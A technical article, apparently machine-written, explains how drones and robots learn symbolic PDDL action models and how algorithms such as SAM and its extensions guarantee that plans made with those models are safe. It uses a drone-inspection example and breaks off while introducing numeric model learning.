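# Safety assurance for robots and drones that plan with learned action models

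## Symbolic action models and how robots learn them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions to take a machine from its present situation to a goal. The field dates from the 1960s. One early system, STRIPS, planned the movements of a robot named Shakey as it pushed boxes through connected rooms, as Arora, Fiorino and colleagues (2018) recount in *A review of learning planning action models*. The program that searches for the sequence, the planner, needs both a goal and an action model, a symbolic description of what each action requires and what it changes.

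Engineers have usually written symbolic action models by hand. Researchers now also build programs that learn them from recorded behaviour, camera images or text. An error in a learned model can cause a robot or drone to act wrongly. Safety assurance means gathering evidence that such a machine is safe enough for a stated use.

### A drone that inspects sites

Take a drone that inspects a set of sites. Four predicates, or templates for facts, describe its world:

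- at(drone, site): the drone is at the site.
- charged(drone): the battery holds enough for the whole mission.
- calm(site): the wind at the site is low enough for flight.
- inspected(site): a drone has inspected the site.

Filling in a template with names gives a fact, such as at(d1, A). A literal is a fact or its negation, and a state assigns true or false to every fact. One drone and two sites give seven facts, and so 2^7 = 128 combinations, some of them physically impossible (such as the drone being at both sites at once). Planners usually list only the facts that hold and treat the rest as false, so the drone's starting state is written {at(d1, A), charged(d1), calm(A), calm(B)}.

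Two actions change the state. Here they are in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which has been the official language of the International Planning Competition since 1998:

```
(:action fly
  :parameters (?d - drone ?from ?to - site)
  :precondition (and (at ?d ?from) (charged ?d) (calm ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?d ?to) (not (at ?d ?from))))

(:action inspect
  :parameters (?d - drone ?s - site)
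  :precondition (at ?d ?s)
  :effect (inspected ?s))
```

The preconditions are the literals that must hold before the action, and the effects are the literals that the action makes true. If Add(a) is the set of facts that action a makes true and Del(a) the set it makes false, the state after the action is

s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

Every fact outside those two sets keeps its value.

Suppose the goal is inspected(B). Inspect(d1, B) is not yet possible because the drone is at A. Fly(d1, A, B) is possible and leads to the state {at(d1, B), charged(d1), calm(A), calm(B)}. Inspect(d1, B) then adds inspected(B), so flying to B and then inspecting it is a plan. Without calm(B) in the starting state, there would be no plan, because the drone can reach B only by flying there, that flight requires calm(B), and no action in the model makes a site calm.

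The parameters keep the model small. With ten drones and a hundred sites, one description of Fly covers 99,000 different flights between sites. The parameters also help a learner, since a record of any one flight is evidence about all of them. PDDL puts the predicates and actions in the domain and the objects, starting state and goal in the problem, so a new mission needs only a new problem file.

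### Between the symbols and the hardware

The planner works on a layer above rotors, camera images and wind speeds, which do not appear in this model. Perception software turns sensor readings into facts: a satellite position close to site B becomes at(d1, B), and an anemometer reading becomes calm(B). Each symbolic action starts a skill, a control routine that runs for seconds or minutes. Fly(d1, A, B) passes a destination to the autopilot, which adjusts the rotors many times a second until the drone arrives.

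Both connections can fail even when the symbolic reasoning is correct. Quartey's dissertation on combining learned robot skills with planning, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), points out that a skill may stop because it succeeded, ran out of time or failed, so the end of a skill does not establish that it had its intended effects. Failing to detect something is likewise not evidence that it is absent, but the planner treats any unlisted fact as false. In the drone model, a missing wind reading keeps the drone on the ground, because Fly requires calm(to) to be on the list. If the engineer had instead required a predicate windy(site) to be false, the same missing reading would have permitted take-off. A plan is therefore correct only relative to its specification, the action model and the software that connects symbols to the world.

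In *Drones For Surveillance and Inspection* (2023), from the European project AIPlan4EU, a planning library produces a plan for one drone to survey an area, then adds visits to each object of interest. Separate bridging software links the actions in the plan to the drones' existing control routines and checks whether they succeed. If the battery is critically low or there is a communication problem, the system may abort the mission or change the plan, for instance by adding a recharging stop.

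### Why engineers want to learn the model

Stern, Lamanna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*, call writing action models a bottleneck for the wider use of planning because it is slow and error-prone. The work requires specialists, whose own knowledge of the domain is limited, and Arora and colleagues note that many potential users settle for easier but less efficient methods. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, list further difficulties for drones: three-dimensional environments, loss of satellite positioning, outside disturbances and limited observations. Hand-written models are therefore not a perfect reference, since an engineer can leave out calm(to) just as a learning program can.

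Action models are usually learned from trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. In the standard form of the task, as stated in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024), the learner is given a set of facts, a set of actions and a set of demonstrations, and must find an action model consistent with every demonstration. The task assumes that some true model generated the demonstrations.

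Many action models can be consistent with the same record. Suppose the only record is one flight of d1 from A to B in the starting state above. The effects are clear, because at(d1, A) became false and at(d1, B) became true, but the preconditions are not. Seven literals held at take-off, four positive and three negative, and any subset of them could be the precondition, which gives 128 candidates. A second flight from A, when the site is windy and already inspected, shows that neither calm(A) nor "A is not inspected" was necessary, which leaves 32 candidates.

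Further flights in calm weather cannot show whether calm(B) is a precondition. If the learner leaves it out, the planner may send a drone into high wind. If the learner keeps every literal that the records have not ruled out, it keeps both calm(B) and "B is not inspected", and the planner cannot send a drone back to reinspect B until the records include such a flight.

### Families of learners

Learning programs differ in what they receive and in how they choose among the candidates. The older ones still supply most of the field's ideas:

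- ARMS (Yang, Wu and Jiang, 2007) turned example plans into weighted logical constraints and looked for the model that satisfied the greatest total weight.
- SLAF (Amir and Chang, 2008) used logical inference to discard models that conflicted with the observations.
- LOCM (Cresswell, McCluskey and West, 2013) worked from sequences of actions alone, with no record of states, and inferred the conditions that each kind of object passes through.
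- FAMA (Aineto, Jiménez Celorrio and Onaindia, 2019) recast learning as a planning problem and could cope with missing observations.
- Safe learning, which *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) set out and Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, extended to actions with parameters, errs on the side of caution so that its plans also work under the true model.

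Most of these methods require predicates supplied by a person and software that detects which facts hold. Newer work tries to reduce these requirements. The learner in *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) receives images, the names of the actions, and a symbolic description of only the final state.

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that starts with no predicates. The robot tries out its skills and records which attempts succeed. When the current action model predicts success for two attempts at the same skill but one of them failed, the system asks GPT-5, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI, for a predicate that separates them. It keeps the predicate only if the resulting action model scores well enough against all the recorded attempts. For example, if two drone flights matched in every listed fact but a gust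 ended one of them, GPT-5 could propose the predicate calm(site).

Language models can also write an action model from a description in ordinary prose, with no recorded behaviour behind it.

### How far real use has come

Planning systems have a long record outside the laboratory. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) cites their use in search and rescue, logistics and space missions, including Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing-1. Learned action models have a much shorter record, and on physical machines they have been used mainly in laboratory work with robot arms.

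Yang and colleagues used a tabletop arm with five skills and five objects. It learned its model in three small scenes, each with fewer than ten possible symbolic states, and the researchers then tested it in a scene with 34. The learned model solved 77 percent of the problems in the learning scenes, while a model written by an expert solved 67 percent. The researchers also set problems the robot could not solve, for which the planner should return no plan. It correctly returned none 67 percent of the time with the learned model and 47 percent with the expert's. In the remaining cases it returned a plan for something the robot could not do.

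The expert's model and the learned model both passed the same test every time in a simulated kitchen. On the real arm, the expert's model did worse than the learned one, so some of the error probably came from GPT-5, which judged from camera images whether each fact held. The figures are rough because there were only five impossible problems and three runs.

Other groups have learned action models from data recorded while people guided the robot. In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025), the system learned from demonstrations in which operators steered a robot arm by moving a smaller one. *Symskill* (2025) extracts actions from a real robot's play data. It groups recorded segments by their effects, and each action's preconditions are the conditions that held before every segment in its group. *UniDomain* (2025) builds a single PDDL domain from real-world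 robot demonstrations.

The drone work is further from real-world use. Huang and colleagues assembled 30 drone domains to test action models written by language models, and ran the resulting plans in simulation. *Integrating Symbolic RL Planning into a BDI-based Autonomous UAV Framework* (2025) also describes work done only in software. The learned component was the planner, which the developers trained by trial and error on a 20-by-20 grid and then tested on a 25-by-25 grid.

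*Structured World-State Reasoning for Agentic Robotic Search* (2026) reports a single 132-second flight in which a real quadrotor reached three waypoints to within 2.5, 5.8 and 2.6 metres. Language-model agents had chosen the waypoints before take-off, without a learned symbolic action model. An image link failed during the flight, so the agents processed the pictures only after landing. None of these three projects flew an aircraft using a symbolic action model learned from data.

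Much of the evidence about the learning algorithms comes from benchmarks. Stern and colleagues compared four algorithms on domains from the International Planning Competition, where a reference model exists and the trajectories are already symbolic. Their setting has one agent, full knowledge of the state, and actions that always have the same outcome. A drone in gusty weather meets the last two conditions only approximately, so a good benchmark score provides evidence about the algorithm but little about any particular aircraft.

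### Verification and validation when the model is an estimate

Engineers verify a product by comparing it with its specification, and validate it by checking whether it does what its users need in the place where they will use it. NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook phrases the verification question as "Was the end product realized right?" and the validation question as "Was the right end product realized?"

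Plan validation, despite its name, is much narrower than either. It mechanically checks that one plan can run and reaches its goal according to one model. A plan validator applies the update rule to Fly(d1, A, B) and Inspect(d1, B), finds inspected(B) in the final state, and accepts the plan. If the model is faulty and omits calm(to), the validator accepts the same plan even when B is windy.

Shrinah and Eder verify the model rather than a single plan. They check whether any plan that reaches a given goal from a given starting state, without unnecessary steps, can violate a stated safety property. For example, the property might be that no drone ever flies to a site that is not calm. The hand-written drone model satisfies this property because Fly requires calm(to). A learned model without that precondition fails the check, and the counterexample shows the engineer what is missing.

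The same check can also pass when the learned model is wrong. If the wind happened to drop during every recorded inspection, a learner could infer that Inspect makes a site calm. The planner could then have a drone inspect windy site A, fly to B and return to A. The model checker would find no violation, because calm(A) holds in the model from the first inspection onward, but the real drone would fly back into the wind.

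When engineers wrote action models by hand, the model was the specification of how actions work. They verified plans and software against it, and separately validated it against the world. A learned model is an estimate from data, so verifying plans and software against it establishes less.

One can still verify that the model fits the data. Yang and colleagues prove that their model agrees with every recorded attempt once the system has resolved all the conflicts it detects, even if GPT-5 misjudges some facts. They also prove that the model's error shrinks towards zero as the robot gathers more data, but this result assumes that GPT-5's judgements are correct and that the search covers a fixed, finite set of possible models. Comparing the learned model with a reference model would be a stronger test, but Stern and colleagues observe that real applications rarely have one. Checking whether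 the learned preconditions and effects are right therefore requires validation with evidence from the environment.

People can still write goals and safety constraints independently of the data, and verification against them keeps its ordinary meaning as long as the model's vocabulary can express them. For example, a rule about wind needs a predicate for wind. If the learner invents its own predicates, an engineer must first establish that the one labelled "calm" is true exactly when the wind is low.

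## When a learned action model is safe to plan with

The evidence for checking a learned action model against the environment is never complete. Researchers can still prove, without seeing the true model, that every action the learned model allows will work in reality and have the predicted result. The proof depends on how the program learns and on a few assumptions about the recordings. The tradeoff is that the model rules out some actions that would have worked.

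### The definition

A model can be consistent with the recordings and still be unsafe. For example, a model that gives Fly the right effects and no preconditions is consistent with every successful flight, but a planner using it would send drones into high wind.

The definition in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* excludes such models. Here a state s contains one literal for every fact, so it includes "B is not inspected" as well as "A is calm". Let pre(a) be the preconditions of action a in the learned model and pre\*(a) its preconditions in the true model. Let a(s) and a\*(s) be the states that follow from carrying out a in state s, according to the learned and the true model. The learned model is safe if, for every state s and every action a:

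if pre(a) ⊆ s, then pre\*(a) ⊆ s and a(s) = a\*(s).

A learned action model is safe to plan with if, whenever it allows an action, the true model allows it too and both predict the same next state. A model whose Fly action has no preconditions fails the first requirement, and one in which inspecting a site also calms the wind fails the second.

A safe model produces no false plans, meaning plans that work in the model but fail in the environment. This follows by induction. A plan begins in the real starting state. The learned model allows the first action there, so the true model does too, and both lead to the same second state. The same reasoning applies to each later action, so the plan ends in the state the planner predicted, which satisfies the goal. Any standard planner can use a safe model.

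The induction covers the intermediate states as well as the last one. Juba (2024) therefore concludes in *Action Model Learning Guarantees* that if an engineer adds a safety constraint and the plan respects it in the learned model, the plan also respects it during execution. Such a constraint can only cover dangers that the model's vocabulary can express, so a plan that runs exactly as predicted can still do harm.

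The definition goes back to *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, whose motivating example is a team of tiny robots delivering drugs inside a human body. Such robots probably could not replan after a failure, so their first plan has to work. A model that forbids every action is safe under this definition but useless, so the interesting question is how much a learned model can allow while staying safe.

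### The learning algorithm

Safe Action Model learning, or SAM, treats a recording as a series of separate steps, each consisting of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. For each action in the recordings it does the following:

1. Start with every literal that the action's parameters can form as a precondition, and with no effects.
2. For each recorded execution, delete the preconditions that were false in the state before it.
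3. Add as an effect every literal that was false before the execution and true after it.

Fly has three parameters: the drone d, the site it leaves (from) and the site it flies to (to). The four predicates of the drone example form seven facts about these parameters, so SAM starts with 14 preconditions, the seven facts and their negations. No state can satisfy all 14, so the planner cannot use an action that never appears in the recordings.

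We can now give SAM the two successful flights from the earlier example. Both sites are calm and uninspected before the first flight, and only the departure site is windy and inspected before the second.

| Fact | Before flight 1 | Before flight 2 | Learned precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| at(d, from) | true | true | must be true |
| at(d, to) | false | false | must be false |
| charged(d) | true | true | must be true |
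| calm(from) | true | false | none |
| calm(to) | true | true | must be true |
| inspected(from) | false | true | none |
| inspected(to) | false | false | must be false |

The first flight removes seven of the 14 literals. The second removes calm(from) and "from is not inspected", which leaves five. The effects are already correct after one flight, because at(d, to) became true and at(d, from) became false.

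The true model's three preconditions are at(d, from), charged(d) and calm(to). SAM keeps all three and adds two. The first, that the drone is not already at its destination, rules out no useful flights. The second, that the destination has not been inspected, prevents the planner from sending the drone to any inspected site. If the drone's home site is calm but already inspected, the planner can send the drone out but cannot bring it back.

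SAM kept "to is not inspected" for the same reason that it kept calm(to): both held before every recorded flight.

The planner will never schedule a flight to an inspected site, so its plans can't produce the observation needed to remove the unnecessary precondition. When a drone carries out a plan made with the safe model, every learned precondition holds before each action, so step 2 has nothing to delete. Every change is also one the model predicted, so step 3 has nothing to add. Extending the model to allow actions in more situations requires flights chosen without it, such as those of a human pilot.

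### Why the learned model is safe

The proof tracks two inclusions through the run of the algorithm. For every action A, the learned preconditions always contain the true ones, and the learned effects are always among the true ones:

pre\*(A) ⊆ pre(A) and eff(A) ⊆ eff\*(A).

Two sentences in the published proof have the first inclusion backwards, but the formula is right. Both inclusions hold at the start, when pre(A) contains every literal and eff(A) contains none. Step 2 preserves the first because a literal that was false when an action succeeded cannot be a real precondition of that action, so deleting it is harmless. Step 3 preserves the second because only actions' effects change facts, so a literal that became true during an action must be one of its effects.

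The true preconditions are among the learned ones, so whenever all the learned preconditions hold, the true ones hold too. This satisfies the first requirement of the definition.

The second requirement needs more care, because SAM may have missed some effects. Suppose every recorded inspection was of a site that had already been inspected. SAM does not list inspected(s) as an effect of Inspect, because it was already true before every inspection. For the same reason, SAM keeps it as a precondition. The learned model therefore allows Inspect only at sites that are already inspected, where the missing effect makes no difference to the next state. The same argument covers every missing effect. An actual effect holds after every execution, so if it never became true during a recorded execution, it must also have held before each one, and SAM keeps it as a precondition.

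The proof assumes that a true model of this form exists, that actions always have the same outcome, and that the recordings show every fact correctly. A wrong sensor reading can make SAM delete a true precondition, and no later recording will restore it.

SAM also assumes that each parameter of an action stands for a different object. For example, a third action, Survey(d, s1, s2), might have only one record, in which site B is both s1 and s2 and is inspected afterwards. The effect could be inspected(s1), inspected(s2) or both, so the record does not show what would happen with two different sites. An extended version of SAM handles this by allowing Survey only when both parameters name the same site or both sites are already inspected, because the result is then the same whichever effects are correct. A second record can resolve the ambiguity. If a survey with A as s1 and B as s2 starts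 with A inspected and leaves B uninspected, then inspected(s2) is not an effect, so inspected(s1) must be. Until the ambiguity is resolved, the planner needs a separate variant of the action for each way of resolving it, and the number of variants can grow exponentially with the number of unresolved effects.

For a real drone, labeling the actions may be the harder problem. Juba points out that the guarantee depends on knowing which recorded changes are instances of the same action. A log from a hand-flown drone contains stick movements and positions, and someone has to decide where one Fly action ends and the next begins. If the learner treated every recorded change as a separate action, it could only repeat each one in the exact state where it first happened.

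### How many recordings it takes

Since SAM starts from a model that forbids everything, it matters how quickly the model becomes useful. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* gives a bound. Assume that missions come from some fixed probability distribution, that all of them are solvable, and that each trajectory records a successful plan for one mission drawn from it. Let S be the number of facts that the parameters of each action can form, added up over all actions. If the number of trajectories m satisfies

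m ≥ (1/ε)(2 ln 3 · S + ln(1/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, SAM returns a model that leaves at most a share ε of new missions unsolved.

The bound on the number of trajectories comes from counting the possible models. A model is inadequate if a new trajectory has a probability greater than ε of containing a step that the model forbids. For any such model, the probability that m independent trajectories all avoid forbidden steps is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). SAM can return the model only if this happens, because the preconditions it learns hold in every observed step. Each of the S facts can appear positively, negatively or not at all in the preconditions, and likewise in the effects, so there are 3^(2S) possible models. The total probability of returning an inadequate one is therefore at most 3^(2S) · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives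 the bound.

The paper's own example is a delivery problem in which a truck moves between locations and loads and unloads packages. There S = 6, and for ε = δ = 0.05 the bound is

20 × (2 × 1.0986 × 6 + 2.9957) ≈ 323.6,

so 324 trajectories are enough. That count includes the location of the truck but not of the packages, which the Load and Unload actions also use. Counting both gives S = 8 and 412 trajectories.

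In the drone example Fly contributes seven facts. Inspect has only a drone and one site as parameters and contributes four, so S = 11 and the bound is

20 × (2 × 1.0986 × 11 + 2.9957) ≈ 543.3,

or 544 trajectories. Demanding that the model miss at most 1 percent of missions instead of 5 raises the number to 2,717. Greater confidence is much cheaper: lowering δ from 5 percent to 0.1 percent raises it only from 544 to 622.

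The numbers of drones and sites do not appear in the formula, because every flight is evidence about Fly in general. The earlier algorithm in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* learned the flight from A to B separately from the flight from B to C. For ten drones and a hundred sites, with the same ε and δ, its bound is about 3.4 billion trajectories.

The bound limits how many solvable missions the planner fails to solve, and neither ε nor δ is a probability of an accident. Under the assumptions of the proof, no plan fails, whether SAM learned from 544 trajectories or one. If the recordings don't cover what a mission requires, the planner returns no plan rather than a bad one. If the operator's work changes, say from first inspections to repeat visits, the safety guarantee still holds, but the 5 percent figure no longer applies because the new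 missions come from a different distribution.

In practice, SAM has needed far fewer recordings than the bound. The researchers tested it on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, adding recorded steps one at a time until the learned model was equivalent to the true one. SAM needed only one trajectory in eleven domains and two in the twelfth, a puzzle about rearranging parked cars. It used between one and 72 individual steps. FAMA, the learner that treats learning as a planning problem, also recovered every model, but it never needed fewer steps than SAM and often needed many more. In the largest version of a floor-painting domain, for example, FAMA needed 52 steps and SAM needed 16.

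The gap is so large because the bound has to hold for every possible distribution of missions, including very repetitive ones. Benchmark solutions tend to use each action several times in different states, and the actions have few parameters, so there are few irrelevant literals to eliminate. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* used four competition domains, two of which are among these twelve, and found that new problems stopped adding new demonstrations after the second one. The experimenters had to give the actions extra parameters to slow learning enough to compare algorithms.

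A drone operator's log is probably closer to the repetitive case. If the company sends drones only to sites that are due for a first inspection, even ten thousand flights will leave the precondition "to is not inspected" in the model. One deliberate flight to an inspected site would remove it, if the flight succeeded.

### Why no safe learner can permit more

Given the same data and no other knowledge, no algorithm can be equally safe and less restrictive.

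Suppose a learner sees the two flights above and returns a model that lets drones fly to inspected sites. Every recorded destination was uninspected, so the same recordings could have come from an environment where Fly requires an uninspected destination, perhaps because inspectors leave equipment on the landing pad. The learner would return the same model there, and plans that fly to inspected sites would fail. The same argument applies to any literal that SAM has kept, because each held before every recorded execution and so could be a true precondition.

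A model more permissive than SAM's can still be safe. The true model meets the definition of safe, and it usually permits more than SAM's does. A learner that guesses may guess right, but nobody can confirm that from the recordings alone. SAM's model is the least restrictive one that anyone can prove safe from those recordings.

An engineer can use knowledge from outside the data to loosen the learned model. If the engineer is sure that inspection has no bearing on flight, they can delete the inspection precondition by hand, and the planner can use the extra flights immediately. The safety guarantee then depends on the engineer's judgement as well as the data. If the engineer is just as confident in deleting calm(to), which flight does require, the guarantee no longer holds.

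### Pessimistic and optimistic models

When the planner finds no plan in a safe model, the operator cannot tell from the model whether the mission is impossible. Suppose that 90 percent of requested missions are possible and that the safe model has no plan for 5 percent of those. The planner then returns no plan for 14.5 percent of all requests, made up of the 10 percent that are impossible and 4.5 percent that the drone could have flown. Nearly a third of the refusals are therefore unnecessary.

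In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, the learner keeps track of every model that fits the data instead of choosing one. This set is called a version space, an idea from Tom Mitchell's early work on machine learning. Listing every model in it would take too long, so the learner stores only the set's two boundaries, and every model that fits lies between them. For preconditions, the pessimistic boundary is the largest set of literals that could all be required. The optimistic boundary consists of the smallest sets that would still explain the data.

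The pessimistic boundary gives the same safe model that SAM learns. The optimistic boundary gives a complete model, meaning that it permits every plan that would work in reality. It allows an action wherever at least one hypothesis allows it, and it treats as possible every result that at least one hypothesis predicts. Expressing this model requires a richer language than the drone model uses, because an action may need alternative preconditions ("calm or not inspected") and may have several possible outcomes.

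Every plan in the safe model works in reality, and the complete model contains every plan that works. Plans from the complete model may fail, but if it contains no plan for a mission, the mission is impossible. If only the complete model contains a plan, the data are not enough to tell whether the mission is possible, and an operator can decide whether it justifies collecting more data.

The complete model depends on failures, which SAM does not use. After the two successful flights, 32 hypotheses remain, one for each subset of the five literals that SAM kept. The optimistic boundary is the empty set, which means that Fly might need nothing at all. Two more flights change this:

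- A flight to a windy, inspected site fails, while the other three candidate literals hold. At least one of calm(to) and "to is not inspected" must therefore be a precondition. The optimistic boundary now has two members, one for each explanation, and 24 hypotheses remain.
- A flight to a calm, inspected site succeeds. This rules out "to is not inspected", so calm(to) must have been the reason for the earlier failure. It is now a certain precondition, and eight hypotheses remain.

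If the failed flight had gone to a windy site without an inspection, only one candidate would have been false, and that failure alone would have identified calm(to). A failure is most informative when it differs from the successes in only one way.

Failed actions do not expand what the safe model permits. They can show that a literal is required, but the safe model already required it. In the example, the planner can send a drone to an inspected site only after the successful fourth flight. An operator who wants only plans that work has no reason to provoke failures.

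Failures help prove that a task is impossible. Suppose the recordings establish that Fly requires a calm destination, that Inspect requires the drone to be at the site, and that no action makes a site calm. If site B is windy, the complete model allows no plan for inspecting it, and the operator knows that more data would not help.

Keeping both boundaries also shows when to stop learning. If the boundaries meet, one hypothesis remains, and under the assumptions it must be the true one. SAM alone cannot detect this because it doesn't determine whether its remaining preconditions are necessary. The data can also rule out every hypothesis. If two flights begin in states that match in every listed fact, and one succeeds while a gust ends the other, no set of preconditions is consistent with both. The program then reports that the data contain errors or that the vocabulary lacks something, which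 in this example is a predicate for gusts. This warning is useful but unreliable, because a missing predicate causes a contradiction only if the recordings include such a pair.

The experiments compared the two models on four competition domains, using half of the demonstrations for learning and half for testing. By construction, the safe model never accepted an impossible action and the complete model never rejected a possible one, so the experiments compared how often the safe model rejected possible actions with how often the complete model accepted impossible ones. The complete model generally did better with few demonstrations, but the safe model overtook it as demonstrations accumulated. The safe model did well in a block-stacking domain where most attempted actions were impossible (882 failures and 66 successes in the data), because strict preconditions are nearly correct there. The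 complete model did better where failures and successes were more evenly balanced.

Aineto and Scala (2026), in *Learning Numeric Action Models with Anytime Guarantees*, extend the method to quantities such as fuel and distance. They propose that a machine act on the safe model and use the complete one to decide what to explore. Both models' guarantees hold after any number of demonstrations. The two models also bound the length of the best plan, because the shortest plan in the safe model is never shorter than the true optimum and the shortest in the complete model is never longer. If these plans have 14 and 12 actions, further learning can shorten the plan by at most two actions. The gap between these bounds closed almost at once in two of the six test domains. It closed slowly in a sailing domain and in one with complicated geometric regions, where most demonstrations were far from the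 limits the learner had to find.

Some learners are designed to choose actions whose outcomes they cannot predict. The one in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) maintains a belief over competing models, predicts the results of different actions, and carries out the action on which the models disagree most. This uses experiments efficiently, but a drone might test whether calm(to) is necessary by flying into the wind, so such experiments belong in a simulator or a netted test hall.

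## Learning from incomplete, noisy and numerical data

SAM's safety proof rests on six assumptions about the recordings and the environment. The inspection drone strains all of them:

- The recordings show every fact before and after every action. An anemometer that drops out for a minute leaves calm(B) unknown.
- Every recorded value is correct. A badly placed anemometer can report high wind at a calm site.
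- An action always has the same result in the same state. A gust can turn back a flight that succeeded the day before.
- Preconditions are plain lists of literals that must all hold, and effects do not depend on circumstances. In high wind, the drone's photographs may be too blurred to count as an inspection.
- Every fact is either true or false. The fact charged(d1) squeezes a battery level and the length of a mission into a single yes or no.
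- The vocabulary contains every fact that affects an outcome. An engineer may never have thought of wind.

Researchers have extended SAM to handle hidden facts, random outcomes, conditional effects and numerical quantities. Each extension keeps some form of guarantee under new assumptions, but the methods below that tolerate incorrect readings do not. None of these methods can handle a fact that is missing from the vocabulary.

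### Facts that the recordings do not show

*Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) allows recordings with gaps, as long as the recorded values are correct. The paper's simpler algorithm, PI-SAM, applies SAM's rules to a fact only when a recording gives the fact's value both before and after the same action.

PI-SAM keeps a literal as a precondition until some record shows both that it was false before the action and what its value was afterwards. A literal that was false before a successful action cannot be a precondition, but deleting it without knowing how the action affects it can make the model unsafe. Suppose a log records site B as uninspected before a successful inspection and then breaks off. This shows that the inspect action does not require an inspected site. But if the learner deleted that precondition without having seen the effect,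 the model would allow inspections of new sites and predict that they stay uninspected.

This caution means the learner needs more data. Suppose that whenever an action succeeds although some literal is false, the recording shows that literal's value both before and after the action with probability at least η. The number of trajectories that guarantees a useful model then grows by a factor of 1/η. For the drone, the earlier bound of 544 trajectories becomes 671 if each reading is independently recorded 90 percent of the time (η = 0.81), and 2,174 if each is recorded half the time (η = 0.25). The experiments showed the same scaling. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the learner needed six recorded steps when every fact was recorded, 55 when each fact was recorded 30 percent of the time, and 563 at 10 percent.

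Real sensors often fail in the conditions that matter. If the anemometer cuts out in strong wind, no recording will show a take-off from a windy site, and PI-SAM will never drop calm(from) as a precondition. The model remains safe, but drones that plan with it cannot take off from windy sites.

The second algorithm, EPI-SAM, combines evidence from several logs. If a site is windy after Inspect in one log and calm after it in another, EPI-SAM can infer that Inspect neither causes nor stops wind, even though neither log records the wind both before and after the action. EPI-SAM can also use ambiguous evidence. Suppose B is uninspected before a drone flies there, the next reading is missing, and B is inspected after Inspect. Either Fly or Inspect had the effect. An ordinary action model cannot express this ambiguity, so EPI-SAM produces a conformant planning problem, in which a plan must reach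 the goal under every remaining possibility. Flying to B and inspecting it meets this requirement, but flying there alone does not.

Le and colleagues prove that no safe method can solve more problems than EPI-SAM from the same recordings. Their experiments used a simplified version without the safety guarantee, so they do not show how well planners solve the conformant problems.

Neither algorithm can help if the vocabulary contains a fact that no recording shows. Any action might require that fact to be true or to be false, so a safe model cannot permit any action.

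### Actions with uncertain results

SAM rules out a literal as an effect of an action if the literal was false after that action even once. This inference fails when an action's outcome varies, as when gusts sometimes turn a drone back. *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) presents SAM+, which learns preconditions as SAM does but estimates an interval for the probability of each possible effect.

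Let n be the number of recorded executions before which a literal was false, and k the number of those in which it became true. Let δ′ be the accepted risk that a single interval is wrong. The intervals, cut off at 0 and 1, are:

- [1 − ln(1/δ′)/n, 1] if the literal always became true (k = n);
- k/n ± √(ln(2/δ′)/(2n)) if it sometimes did;
- [0, ln(1/δ′)/n] if it never did.

(The published condition for the first case refers to executions where the literal already held, but the proof needs the version given here.)

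The drone model has 22 literals across its two actions, so a total risk of 5 percent that any interval is wrong is divided among them, giving δ′ = 0.05/22 for each. If 194 of 200 recorded flights arrived, the interval for arrival is 0.97 ± 0.13, or 0.84 to 1. A planner that uses SAM+ maximises the success rate it can guarantee, so it plans with 0.84. Over a mission of ten flights, this guarantees only a 17 percent chance that all arrive, while the observed rate would give 74 percent. If all 200 flights had arrived, the lower limit for a single flight would be 0.97.

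With enough data, plans made with SAM+ succeed almost as often as the operators who supplied the recordings. For one drone, two sites and missions of two actions, with ε = δ = 0.05, the worst-case formula gives about 136 trillion trajectories, compared with 1,291 from the corresponding formula for actions whose results are certain.

SAM+ also assumes that an action's effects occur independently, which is wrong for Fly. A drone that turns back fails both to leave A and to arrive at B. If each effect has a probability of 0.97, the model predicts a 2.9 percent chance that the drone ends up at both sites and another 2.9 percent chance that it ends up at neither. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) drops this assumption. Its algorithm instead requires each action to have only a few possible outcomes, each of which may change any number of facts. Fly would have two outcomes,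 arriving and turning back.

### Effects that depend on circumstances

Suppose a drone can attempt an inspection in any weather, but the inspection succeeds only if the site is calm. If SAM receives one attempt in calm air and one in wind, it deletes calm(s) from the preconditions because the drone carried out the action in wind. It also lists inspected(s) as an effect because the attempt in calm air produced it. The resulting model wrongly predicts that inspections will succeed in a storm.

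*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) extends SAM to such cases. Its algorithm, Conditional-SAM, lists every condition that could trigger each effect and crosses off those the recordings contradict. If both attempts were at uninspected sites with a charged drone, wind was the only difference between them, so calm(s) must be the trigger. If the drone in the windy attempt also had a low battery, calm(s) and charged(d) both remain candidates. The model then permits an inspection only when both hold or neither does, because in those cases the result is the same whichever is the real trigger.

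The method still needs complete and correct recordings. It also assumes that each effect has a single trigger, and a person must state the largest number of literals that a trigger can contain. That limit largely determines how many recordings the method needs. Fly has seven facts, so each effect has 15 candidate triggers if the limit is one literal, 99 if it is two, and 379 if it is three. The researchers prove that the number of recordings needed by any safe learner grows exponentially with this limit.

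Caution can also make a model too complicated to use. In three of six test domains, planners solved every test problem with the learned model. In a fourth, about building roads for cars, the model permitted 99 percent of the possible actions, but the planners solved only 25 percent of the problems and ran out of time on the rest. They solved no problems in the domain with the longest triggers.

### Batteries, distances and other numbers

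*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) presents N-SAM, which handles quantities. N-SAM assumes that numerical preconditions are linear inequalities, such as "battery at least 30 percent", that must all hold, and that each new value is a weighted sum of the old values plus a constant.

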